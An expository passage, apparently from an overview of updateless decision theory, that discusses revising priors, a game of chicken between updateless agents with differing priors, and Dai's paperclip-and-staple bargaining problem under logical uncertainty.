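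Macé and colleagues deliberately leave open how to choose the revised prior. One popular rule is to assign some probability to the new possibility while keeping the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. They cite philosophers who reject this as a general rule, because thinking of a new possibility may be a reason to reconsider the old ones. It may also be hard to tell a new possibility from new evidence. If Alice had vaguely known that some drivers are stubborn but had given them a probability of one in a million, she would have to keep that figure even if it now seemed foolish to her.

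Demski would let the agent change its prior. He imagines programmers who want an AI to use humanity's prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. He argues that if one candidate would lead to disaster as judged by the other, the programmers should let the AI find out which is correct and then use that one, rather than fix its policy by giving each a weight of 1/2. He thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. In the discussion of his essay, someone who helped develop the original proposal says that it also allowed an agent to revise its prior after reflecting on the principles for choosing one.

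### When updateless agents meet

Two updateless agents with different priors may do badly together. In the original game of chicken, each driver gets 6 if both swerve, 7 for driving on alone, 2 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. Suppose each can see the other's policy, and each must choose between driving on regardless and a yielding policy, which is to swerve if the other's policy is to drive on regardless. Two drivers with the yielding policy both swerve. If a driver's prior gives probability 0.8 to the other having the yielding policy, driving on regardless has an expected payoff of 7 × 0.8 = 5.6, and yielding has an expected payoff of 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 5.2. If both drivers have such priors, both drive on and crash. Each sees the other's policy before the crash, but neither changes course, because each chose its policy using a prior that it does not update. With a common prior, and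 common knowledge that both reason this way, neither could keep the probability at 0.8, because it implies that the other will drive on.

Soto argues that this problem is general. An agent can respond well to others if its actions depend on what it learns about them, but they may exploit its responsiveness. Ignoring what it learns avoids exploitation but risks a crash. No rule for balancing these two risks works for every prior, and an updateless agent has to choose one before it has any experience of the others.

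Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who helped develop decision theories of this kind, replied that he did not recognise Soto's picture of updateless agents as afraid of information. In his view, learning just means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted, and such an agent should never need to stay ignorant unless somebody is willing to accept a loss to punish it for knowing something. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but said that their priors determine how they use what they learn, and that he had seen no convincing argument that the priors of very intelligent agents would lead them to coordinate.

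Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. Soto points out that as a Go-playing machine becomes more capable, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of itself does not. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. Yudkowsky's reply explains why an updateless agent has no reason to avoid learning the truth, but not why two such agents should have started with compatible priors.

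Agents with different goals may need to agree on how much to pretend not to know. In Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), one agent wants only paperclips and another only staples. Omega has put the first in charge of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, because a certain digit of π is odd. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put the second in charge of a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple maximiser asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. With a prior of 1/2 on the digit being odd, the swap is worth far more to each of them than keeping control.

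Dai then asks how two people about to build an AI together should weight their respective goals. They could fix the weights now, although the weights may look wrong once they know more, or they could let the AI set them later. If they follow the staple maximiser's reasoning, they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do today. But they could choose from many states of greater ignorance, and each person may prefer the one that gives them the better deal.
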